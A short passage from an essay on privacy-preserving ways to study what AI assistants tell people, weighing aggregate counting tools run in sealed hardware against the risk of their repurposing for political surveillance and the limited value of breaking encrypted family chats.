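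A more ambitious option is to run something like Clio inside the sealed hardware, so that only counts of common subjects and answers leave it. Researchers could then see that an assistant had begun giving many people the same odd advice about a vaccine, without learning who had asked. But software built to count questions about vaccines could also count questions about a banned party, so outsiders would have to be able to check every change to what it counts.

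Breaking the encryption of family chats would add little to what these methods can reveal. An investigator who read every message between a brother and sister would see that he had repeated a claim, but would still have to ask them whether an AI had given it to him and whether she believed it.
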